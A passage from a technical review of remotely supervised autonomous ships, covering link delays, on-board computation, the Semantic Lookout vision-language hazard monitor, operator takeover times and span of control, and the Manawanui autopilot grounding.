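The two journeys over the link take 0.35 seconds, or 2 percent of the 18-second total. Most of the rest is the 12.5 seconds the radar and tracking software need to establish that the ferry has turned, and then the wait for the planner. A faster connection would therefore hardly help in this encounter. In 18 seconds the ships move about 145 metres relative to each other, which is acceptable when they are miles apart but not in a narrow channel.

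Steering by camera skips the first three stages and takes about 0.55 seconds. The assumed figures for video look reasonable, because *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average of 0.2 seconds from camera to screen on a road vehicle. But half a second is a long delay for steering. Waddell (2024) reports in *Optimising 5G for low latency broadcast production* that people adjusting television cameras remotely become slower and less accurate once the delay exceeds 0.1 seconds, and lose much of their sense of control beyond 0.3 seconds. When the delay is long enough, they make a small movement and wait to see its effect. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that driving a car remotely becomes nearly impossible when the pictures are more than half a second late.

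Ships allow more delay because they move slowly and take many seconds to respond to the helm. At a docking speed of one knot, a ship covers only 28 centimetres in 0.55 seconds. But with a connection that barely met both Bureau Veritas limits, the delay would be 3.5 seconds and the ship would cover 1.8 metres. That could be enough to make it hit the quay rather than touch it gently, so limits for docking should be stricter than for open water.

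### What has to run on the ship

If a computation has to finish sooner than a broken link might recover, it belongs on the ship.

| Computation | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following the approved route | Ship | The rudder needs constant small corrections |
| Sensor fusion and collision avoidance | Ship | Traffic keeps moving while the link is down |
| Detecting a lost link and entering a fallback state | Ship | Nobody ashore can do it |
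| Voyage and weather planning | Shore or ship | There are usually hours to spare |
| Ranking alerts from several ships | Shore | It needs data from the whole fleet |
| Interpreting unusual scenes with a large AI model | Shore or ship | Large models need powerful computers, but the ship may need the answer when the link is down |

Xiang and colleagues describe a system in which the ship sends sensor data ashore, and the remote operations centre analyses the situation, decides what to do and sends back commands. This suits remote control, but if collision avoidance ran only ashore, a broken link would cut the ship off from both the operator and the planner. Porathe's proposal avoids this problem because it runs a copy of the ship's software ashore and keeps the original aboard.

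Fusing data on the ship also saves link capacity. The two lidars in Smirnov and Tomforde's simulation produced about 20 megabits per second, whereas a fused track needs only a few numbers. But an operator who receives only tracks can't check the sensor data behind them. A sensible compromise is to send tracks all the time and let the operator request the radar picture or a camera view of one object.

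### Showing that data are late or missing

Data from the ship can already be out of date when they reach the operator. When a ship moves from one mobile base station to the next, the connection drops briefly, and the network stores the data and delivers them afterwards. The display should therefore calculate the age of data from when the sensor took the reading rather than from when the data arrived. This requires the clocks on ship and shore to agree.

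Frozen video is particularly dangerous because a still picture of an empty sea looks much like a live one. A running clock in the picture would help operators notice the freeze, as would dimming the picture when it stops.

If no position data arrive for a minute, a ferry moving at 10 knots will have travelled about 310 metres. A symbol left at the last measured position will be wrong, and operators can mistake one that continues along the old course for a measurement. The display could show the last measured position as a hollow symbol and the predicted position as a dashed one, inside an area that grows with time. If the ferry may have turned, the area after a minute should include everywhere within 310 metres of the last measured position.

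The operator also needs to know the state of the link: the current delay, how much data is being lost, and whether the ship has received the last command. Approvals should expire, because they can arrive late. For example, if the operator approves the turn behind the ferry just as the link breaks, the network might deliver the approval 40 seconds later. The ship should check that the proposal is still valid before acting on it, and notify the operator if it isn't.

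The position of these indicators also matters. In the harbour trial reported in *Foundation models on the bridge*, a map showed how long ago the system had detected a hazard. Participants watching the camera view often missed this information, and they wanted it in the camera picture.

### When the link fails

The ship and the centre can detect a failure by exchanging a short message every second or so. The difficulty is choosing how many missed messages should count as a failure.

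*A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports 44 interruptions on one ship in 83.5 hours and 364 on another in 131.7 hours. Most lasted about a second or less. If the second ship had been uncrewed and had stopped at every interruption, it would have stopped nearly three times an hour. However, these counts are for individual Starlink terminals, and both ships had several, so many of the interruptions may not have broken the ship's connection.

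Breaks caused by an obstructed view of the sky happened mainly in port. At Dubrovnik, where a bridge probably blocked part of the sky, one terminal lost its link for several seconds and recovered only at the next change of satellite, which Starlink schedules every 15 seconds. A ship in open water with no other connection could therefore reasonably wait a little over 15 seconds before treating a break as a failure, but it would have to react sooner near a quay or other traffic.

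Connections are often worst in the places where the system has the least time to respond. Cranes and dry docks weaken mobile signals, and bridges block satellite signals. Using both kinds of link helps because they usually fail for different reasons, but both antennas could lose power at the same time. The owner should test for this shared failure before treating the links as independent.

The ship can respond to a lost link in stages. During a short break, it would continue on its approved route and keep avoiding traffic. If the break lasted, the ship could slow down and try another link, then enter the fallback state that the MASS Code calls for. In the encounter with the ferry, the cargo ship has to give way whether or not anyone is connected, so it should already have permission to make the turn if the link fails before the operator approves it.

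A break in the link while the operator is steering raises another problem. On the small ferry in *Foundation models on the bridge*, the joystick takes effect immediately but takes over gradually. The operator's command starts at half strength and the software's at full strength. Over a set period, the operator's rises to full strength and the software's falls to zero. If the two commands call for equal force in opposite directions, the ferry at first still goes the software's way.

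If the signal drops while the operator is taking over, control returns to the software. That is sensible if the operator was taking over for convenience, but not if the software had got the scene wrong. In that case, holding position would usually be safer, if there is room.

### Semantic Lookout

The ferry trial was part of a project by Christensen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Stanford University. Their system, Semantic Lookout, is the one that picks a cautious path in unusual scenes while the operator prepares to take over. It combines a fast check with a slower one:

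1. A vision-language model describes the camera image in one sentence. Software converts the sentence into numbers and compares it with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. If even the closest match is too different, the system raises an alert.
2. Other software marks the water in the image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths across it, keeping at least 40 pixels from anything that is not water.
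3. A slower vision-language model receives the image with the paths numbered. It briefly describes the hazard and chooses a path or tells the ferry to hold position.
4. The ferry follows the path at one knot until the alert clears or the operator takes over.

The ferry holds position if the slower model gives no answer or an invalid one. The software fixes the paths to the map before the model answers, so the paths don't move if the ferry drifts while waiting. But the software doesn't check again whether another boat has moved into the chosen path.

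The team tested the fast check on 100 ordinary images and 10 with artificial hazards, such as a burning dock. It detected all 10 hazards and raised false alarms on about 4 percent of the ordinary images. Ten hazards are too few to establish reliability, since a monitor that misses a quarter of hazards could still detect all ten by luck. The false alarms may be a bigger problem. The check runs once every one or two seconds, so a 4 percent rate would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if each image were independent. Successive images are similar, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, but an operator with ten ferries would still soon start to ignore the alarms.

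#### Speed and understanding

The team tested the slower model on 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with a description written by a person. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, and the rest was for explaining why it mattered and suggesting a suitable action.

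| Model | Average time | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5 s | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 s | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 17.2 s | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 s | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 s | 0.87 |

Waiting a minute instead of six seconds raised the score by 0.04, which is within the margin of error. A ship at 12 knots travels 370 metres in a minute, so the faster models are the better choice. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The judge was a version of GPT-5 and might have been biased towards answers from related models, although it was not shown which model had written each answer.

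The models were weak on small objects, which the average score does not show. No model scored above 0.62 on diver flags, and models often mistook them for ordinary buoys. Some of the worst answers still recommended a sensible action, such as slowing down, without identifying the hazard. An operator could easily conclude from such an answer that the model had understood the scene.

#### Agreement with people

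At least 11 people then marked the paths they considered acceptable in each scene. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them marked it. The table compares the best-performing model, GPT-5 with low reasoning, with two simple rules. The model's choice was the majority of three attempts.

| Scenes with an acceptable choice | GPT-5 | Always hold position | Always take the path furthest to starboard |
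|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Diver flag | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Person in the water | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Warning sign | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 27 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The model did best overall, but its advantage over the starboard rule came entirely from the scenes with fires and signs, which AI had added to the pictures. In the scenes with real flags and people, going to starboard was acceptable slightly more often than the model's choice, though human judges rarely thought it the best option. With only ten scenes of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

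Describing a scene well did not guarantee a good choice. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for understanding, but in every category its choices were acceptable exactly as often as they would have been if it had always held position. It probably held position in most scenes. The human judges saw only the same single image as the model, so their agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety.

#### Fires and the live trial

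In the ten fire scenes, the team simulated where each choice would take the ferry. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had moved it an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer, and going to starboard brought it 2.9 metres closer. One scene accounted for more than half of GPT-5's total gain, and in some scenes its choices brought the ferry slightly closer to the fire. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed still and the ferry started from rest, so it does not account for how far a moving vessel would travel while the model was running.

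The live trial consisted of five runs past a diver flag on a buoy. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, it identified the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy. The operator then took control and docked. All five participants docked safely. The study describes them as experts, but three had never driven a boat and none had driven one remotely. Several could not tell whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion, and they found its explanations too long to read while acting.

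The runs show that the parts can work together on a real vessel, except for the fast check, because the team raised each alert by hand. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published follow-up in which the system raises the alerts itself.

#### Whether a slow, fallible model should steer

The model may take half a minute to answer and chose an unacceptable path in 13 of 40 scenes, so many navigators would object to giving it this job. The team replies that the model has very little freedom. It acts only after an alert, chooses only from short paths that other software has checked, and cannot change the voyage plan. The operator can override it at any time. The team also recommends using a model that answers in under ten seconds, repeating the assessment as the scene changes, and using slower models only when there is time.

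These limits make a bad choice less dangerous, but the check on the paths shows only that a path looks like open water in one camera image, so it could miss shallow water or a boat about to cross. The design treats holding position as the safe default, though the team acknowledges that stopping can sometimes increase the risk. The models ran in the cloud, so a broken link could cut the ship off from both the operator and the model. The team suggests smaller models that could run aboard, which would remove the model's dependence on the link.

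The results suggest a more limited role for the model, which was better at recognising hazards than at choosing paths. It could mark an area to avoid, such as the water around a diver flag, and leave the route to a conventional planner that also uses radar and charts. The operator would then have one specific claim to check against the camera picture, and a mistaken warning would usually cause only a small detour.

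## How long an operator needs to take control, and of how many ships

A cautious manoeuvre like the ones Semantic Lookout chooses gives the operator more time to take over. Published figures for how long people need range from about 20 seconds to several minutes.

### Time needed and time available

In a handover, the operator's response time starts at the alarm. The operator has to find the right ship on the display, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out. In a takeover, the operator first has to notice the problem. That can take any length of time, and an operator busy with another ship may not notice it at all.

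The time available depends on the traffic and on how the ship handles. The ferry is 19 minutes from its closest point of approach. To pass a mile from it with a 30° turn to starboard, the cargo ship must start turning about 10 minutes before that point, which leaves the operator about 9 minutes to understand the situation and decide what to do.

Researchers can measure how long an operator needs to take control either by setting a deadline and counting how many people meet it, or by letting people take over at their own pace and timing them. Both methods give results in seconds or minutes, so it is easy to mistakenly compare figures that mean different things.

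### Out of the loop

An officer who steers by hand sees the effect of each helm order and corrects the next one. A supervisor gets no such feedback and may gradually stop following what the system is doing. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, accepts that anyone who monitors several ships will routinely be out of the loop, and that this may do no harm while the automation works. But when a ship meets conditions that its automation can't handle, the operator may miss the problem, misread it or act too late.

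In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who therefore gets the hard and unusual cases. People also lose skills they don't use. The more reliable the automation is, the less often the operator steers, and the worse they will be at steering when the automation fails, which is probably when they will need more skill than usual.

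Reliable automation can still make ships safer overall, even if operators get less practice. Suppose better software cuts the failures in a fleet from 100 a year to one, while lack of practice raises the share that operators mishandle from 10 to 50 percent. Accidents would still fall from ten a year to one every two years. But Bainbridge's argument does mean that a safety calculation for improved software can't assume that the operator stays as good as before.

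Regular practice in a simulator is the obvious remedy for fading ship-handling skills. Porathe also proposes controls that require less manual skill. An operator who can no longer handle a ship well could still enter a heading and speed, or drag the planned route around a group of fishing boats, and would use a joystick only in an emergency. This seems sensible, although the operator would still need to judge which heading to enter, and that ability can also fade.

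People can be out of the loop even when they are aboard. Porathe's example is the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. That morning the engine control room had received 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon the alarms came back, and the automation shut down the generators to protect them from damage. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored enough power.

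Twenty-one minutes passed between the first afternoon alarm and the blackout. Porathe suspects that the engineers did not realise the alarms could end in a shutdown, and argues that the crew should have been able to defer it, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. Porathe reconstructed the events from an interim report and press coverage, before the final accident report came out. If this account is right, the engineers knew about the oil but not what the automation would do next, and a longer warning of the same kind might not have helped them.

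### The Trondheim experiment

The most direct evidence about remote operators comes from *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. In the study, 32 people supervised autonomous ferries from shore. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Each person went through a handover and then a takeover.

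The researchers varied how long people watched before the event (5 or 30 minutes), how many ferries they supervised (one or three), how much time they had to respond (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system. People did worse when they had three ferries, only 20 seconds, or no decision support. The longer watch affected boredom but made little difference to performance. Navigators and gamers did about equally well.

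*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both cover the same five factors but name some of them differently. Cheng and colleagues' "pre-warning", an on-screen request to take over, appears to be the same as Veitch and colleagues' "decision support".

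In the scenario Cheng and colleagues analysed, an 8.4-metre ferry is crossing a canal when a boat approaches. The ferry stops to let the boat pass, as programmed, but is then in the path of a second boat. The software can't deal with both, so the operator has to take control before the second boat hits the ferry. This is in effect a handover when the warning is on, and a takeover when it is off.

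The paper gives the results as proportions. The counts in the table follow from those proportions and from totals elsewhere in the paper.

| Time available | Ferries supervised | Warning | Took control before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One or three | With or without | 14 of 14 |
| 20 seconds | One | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 20 seconds | One | No | 3 of 4 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Yes | 3 of 4 |
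| 20 seconds | Three | No | 0 of 8 |

When given 20 seconds, 8 of 18 people took control in time. Most of those who supervised a single ferry or received a warning succeeded, but all eight who supervised three ferries without a warning failed. The groups are tiny, but that result is hard to attribute to chance.

Three of the 22 people who took control in time still had a collision afterwards. Cheng and colleagues also judged whether both boats were still at a safe distance, about 15 metres, at the moment of takeover. They estimate that people given 60 seconds took control in time and at a safe distance 69 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people given 20 seconds.

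#### What the Bayesian network adds

Cheng and colleagues put these results into a Bayesian network, which links each condition to the outcomes through probabilities. An analyst can enter a condition, such as three ferries, to get the chance of failure, or enter a failure to see which conditions probably led to it. For failed takeovers, the network ranks available time first, task complexity second and pre-warning third.

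The ranking makes the difference between complexity and warning look more definite than it is. The next table gives the chance of a failed takeover, calculated from the network's probabilities with every other condition equally likely.

| Factor | Harder condition | Easier condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 38% with 20 seconds | 0% with 60 seconds |
| Task complexity | 31% with three ferries | 6% with one ferry |
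| Pre-warning | 31% without a warning | 6% with a warning |

Available time clearly ranks first, while complexity and warning are tied. The statistical tests don't support the network's placing of complexity above warning either, since they gave stronger evidence that the warning affected takeover time (p = 0.007) than that complexity did (p = 0.035). A centre choosing between better warnings and fewer ships per operator should not rely on this ranking.

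The experiment also can't isolate the effect of extra ships. People with three ferries had 15 other boats to watch, and people with one had fewer than ten, so some of the difficulty may have come from the traffic. In other respects the test was easy. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request to take over. Thirty minutes is also a small part of a normal watch, so the weak effect of boredom is not very reassuring.

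Sixteen navigators, 11 of them with the highest class of licence, were no quicker than 16 gamers at taking over a small ferry with a joystick. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) had reported an advantage for gamers in some combinations of conditions, which the published abstract no longer mentions. Gamers may well be good at noticing a boat on a screen and moving a stick. But the result for experience also needs careful interpretation, because the canal experiment did not test whether gamers would know that a loaded cargo ship needs several minutes to slow down, or what the crew of a crossing ship would expect.

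### Why the estimates run from seconds to minutes

*Foundation models on the bridge* cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues, which suggests that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

Ship's masters report needing much longer. A master is often away from the bridge while a junior officer keeps watch, and has to take charge at short notice when the officer calls. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for an operator being called to take control of an autonomous ship. They asked 47 masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call.

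The masters also described their most recent call and their most stressful one. On average, they needed about the same time in both, 3.2 and 3.1 minutes, but had 10.3 minutes available in the most recent call and 8.1 in the most stressful. Wróbel and colleagues think the masters responded no faster to the stressful calls because a master hurries to the bridge in either case and finds out how urgent the problem is only on arrival. The times they gave did not depend on their experience.

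The ship has to be safe even when the operator is slow, so the average time needed to take control is a poor basis for a design. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, and the longest time given was 10 minutes.

The three sources measured different things:

| Source | What the figure is | Why it may not fit an operator ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A deadline of 20 or 60 seconds, set by the researchers | The operator was already watching, and the ferry was small and slow |
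| Shyshova and colleagues | How long takeovers lasted in simplified scenarios | Inland vessels and simple traffic |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Masters' memories of how long they needed after a call | It includes the walk to the bridge, but the master then has a colleague to ask and a window to look through |

In the Trondheim study, people who were watching a small ferry pressed a button within 60 seconds in 14 attempts, which does not show that 60 seconds is enough time to take over a ship. An operator ashore might be quicker than a master because they have no stairs to climb, but they also have no officer beside them who has been following the traffic. Three minutes is a reasonable planning figure for a large ship, but none of these studies timed an operator ashore taking over a cargo ship.

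The masters' opinions of the handovers suggest that lacking a colleague matters. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. Eleven found the alarms no help at all, but only one said that of the officer.

An officer handing over control can explain what they have tried and what worries them, and can answer questions, whereas an alarm usually gives only one fact. Software that hands over control should therefore report what it has detected, what it has tried and how much time the operator has left to act.

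### An alarm at 19 minutes and an alarm at 4

The cargo ship and the ferry approach each other at 15.6 knots, so they get about 0.8 miles closer if an operator takes 3 minutes to understand the situation. The effect of this delay on safety depends on when the alarm sounds. The table shows how far from the ferry the cargo ship would pass if the operator turned it 30° to starboard after understanding the situation, assuming that the ship turns instantly.

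| Time before the turn begins | Alarm 19 minutes before closest approach | Alarm 4 minutes before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 miles | 0.55 miles |
| 1 minute | 1.64 miles | 0.48 miles |
| 3 minutes | 1.49 miles | 0.32 miles |
| 10 minutes | 0.95 miles | Too late |

With the early alarm, an operator who took 3 minutes would lose less than a quarter of a mile of passing distance. Even an operator as slow as the slowest master would pass nearly a mile away. With the late alarm, an operator who took 3 minutes would pass at 0.32 miles, hardly better than the 0.26 miles from doing nothing. Even an instant 90° turn at that point would give only 0.36 miles. A real cargo ship would do worse, since it needs time to begin turning.

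An alarm could come this late if, for example, the planner had spent 15 minutes trying to solve the problem itself or the ferry had changed course. The masters in the survey most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that this may be because officers call the master too late. Software with a fixed period for solving problems by itself could easily alert the operator too late as well.

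The latest safe moment for an alarm is easy to calculate once somebody has decided how long the operator needs:

latest alarm = latest start of the manoeuvre + time the operator needs

If action must start no later than 10 minutes before the closest approach, an operator who needs 3 minutes to take control should get the alarm at least 13 minutes before it. An operator who needs 10 minutes should get the alarm at least 20 minutes before, which is slightly before this encounter begins. The MASS Code calls for "ample time" without specifying a length, and a calculation like this would help an owner justify one.

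Porathe suggests that each operator work at a stated readiness level, with a maximum response time that depends on how many ships they have and how busy the waters are. The software would use this information to alert the operator earlier when they are likely to be slow. But early alarms are often unnecessary. Nineteen minutes before the closest approach, the software may well still find a good manoeuvre by itself, and an operator who is alerted about every crossing ship will soon stop hurrying to respond.

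### Whether one person can watch six ships

The figure of six ships per operator comes from the European project MUNIN. Porathe reports that the project envisaged this only for the open ocean with very little traffic. In complex waters each operator would have fewer ships, and for mooring probably only one. Shifts would mix these duties so that no operator spent the whole day watching empty sea.

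An operator watching six ships has 10 minutes an hour for each, assuming they never take a break, write a log or answer a call. How they divide that time matters as much as the total. If they watch each ship for 10 minutes straight, it then goes unwatched for 50 minutes, and the whole encounter with the ferry could begin and end in that time. If they rotate every minute, no ship goes unwatched for more than 5 minutes, but they have to change ships 60 times an hour and recall the traffic around each one. One minute is also too short for an operator who needs 3 minutes to understand a situation.

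An operator supervising six ships can't be expected to notice sudden problems without help. Because the operator relies on the system to hand over control, this arrangement offers little protection when the sensors miss a hazard, such as a wooden boat.

Calls can also overlap. Suppose that each ship needs its operator for half an hour once a day, at a random time. An operator with six ships would receive about five calls every eight days while still busy with another ship, and an operator with three ships would receive about one. If the ships were more reliable and each called only once in ten days, overlaps would be a hundred times rarer. These figures assume that calls are independent, but ships that share a storm, a satellite network or a faulty software update may all need help at once.

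If a centre has one operator for every six ships, an operator who is steering one ship has to leave the other five to somebody else or to their software. The centre therefore needs spare people, which reduces the saving in crew.

There is little evidence on how many ships people can handle, and most of it is discouraging. In the Trondheim experiment, people did worse with three ferries than with one. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* reports simulator trials in which six people supervised uncrewed cargo ships through a system built on ordinary bridge equipment. It found that human perceptual limits caused problems even though the designers had used parts they assumed were reliable. *Foundation models on the bridge* concludes that nobody has published a demonstration of one person supervising several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

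Some evidence suggests that one operator may be able to handle several ships. The captain in Murai's study coped with four, but only while watching recordings. Engineers in Norway are trying out supervising the machinery of three ships, but a machinery fault often leaves more time to respond than a crossing ferry does.

This evidence does not refute MUNIN's six-ship proposal, which is mostly untested on quiet ocean crossings. The canal test, with 15 boats and a 20-second deadline, was very different from such a crossing, where an operator might have 20 minutes' notice of another ship. The evidence against the six-ship arrangement applies much more strongly to harbours and short ferry routes. Man and Persson, who write about remote operations centres for electric car ferries, expect that operators may have to supervise several ferries at once. These ferries are never far from the next docking,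 so their operators would have no quiet ocean passages in which to catch up.

A useful trial would start with one ship per operator and add more, with realistic gaps between events and some events that overlap. It should record what happens on all the ships, not only the one in trouble, because the main risk of giving one person six ships is to the ones they are not steering.

### Manawanui and the forgotten autopilot

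More time or fewer ships to supervise would not help an operator who is wrong about what the ship is doing. HMNZS *Manawanui*, a crewed New Zealand navy survey ship, ran onto a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 with officers at the controls in good visibility. The ship later sank, but all 75 people aboard survived. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage recorder.

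| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship is on autopilot, on a heading of 340° towards land |
| 18:14:47 | An officer tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts to sound |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern and raises the power to 80 percent |
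| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100 percent, with the thrusters still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain full control |

The ship had two thrusters that swivel to steer it. While the autopilot was on, they responded to the officer's orders for more power but not to the orders for a new direction, so the attempt to stop made the ship go faster. It had been about half a mile from the reef at 6 knots, which would have given the crew roughly 5 minutes, but the ship hit the reef in about 3.

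The crew of HMNZS Manawanui believed that the thruster controls had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The inquiry found no evidence of a steering or control failure, and the ship was still on autopilot. The first step in the procedure for a thruster control failure is to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have solved the problem, but nobody did this.

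By the measures used in takeover studies, the crew did quite well at first. Just over a minute after the failed turn, the officer recognized and said that the ship was not responding. The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between that turn and hitting the reef, which is about as long as a master says they need in an emergency. But they had settled on the wrong explanation, and they did not correct it when they had more time. After the ship hit the reef, nearly 10 more minutes passed before anyone disengaged the autopilot.

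A single accident can't show how often people make this mistake, and the display was not the only cause. The inquiry listed twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. The supervising officer had not finished all the training courses for the thrusters. Either a clearer autopilot light or a crew who knew the system better might have saved the ship.

An operator ashore could make the same mistake more easily. On a bridge, a control that does nothing suggests either a fault or the wrong mode. Ashore, the operator might also suspect a slow link or a lost command, and might wait a few seconds to see whether the ship responds, because they can't feel it speeding up. Someone who moves between six ships also has to keep track of each ship's mode, since one may be on autopilot, another under remote control and another in a fallback state.

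The design of the controls can reduce this risk. Porathe's proposed joystick suspends the automation only when the operator presses a button on top of it. An operator who pushed the stick without pressing the button would leave the automation in control, much as *Manawanui*'s crew did. On the small ferry that tested Semantic Lookout, moving the joystick is enough to begin taking control. This prevents that mistake, but bumping the joystick by accident could interrupt a good manoeuvre.

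A centre could keep the button for disengaging the autopilot and still warn the operator. If someone moves a control while the autopilot is steering, the screen should immediately show "autopilot has control" beside that button. It should also show the ordered and actual thruster angles together. On *Manawanui*, these clearly differed for more than a minute before the ship ran aground, which would have been a reason to check whether the autopilot was on.
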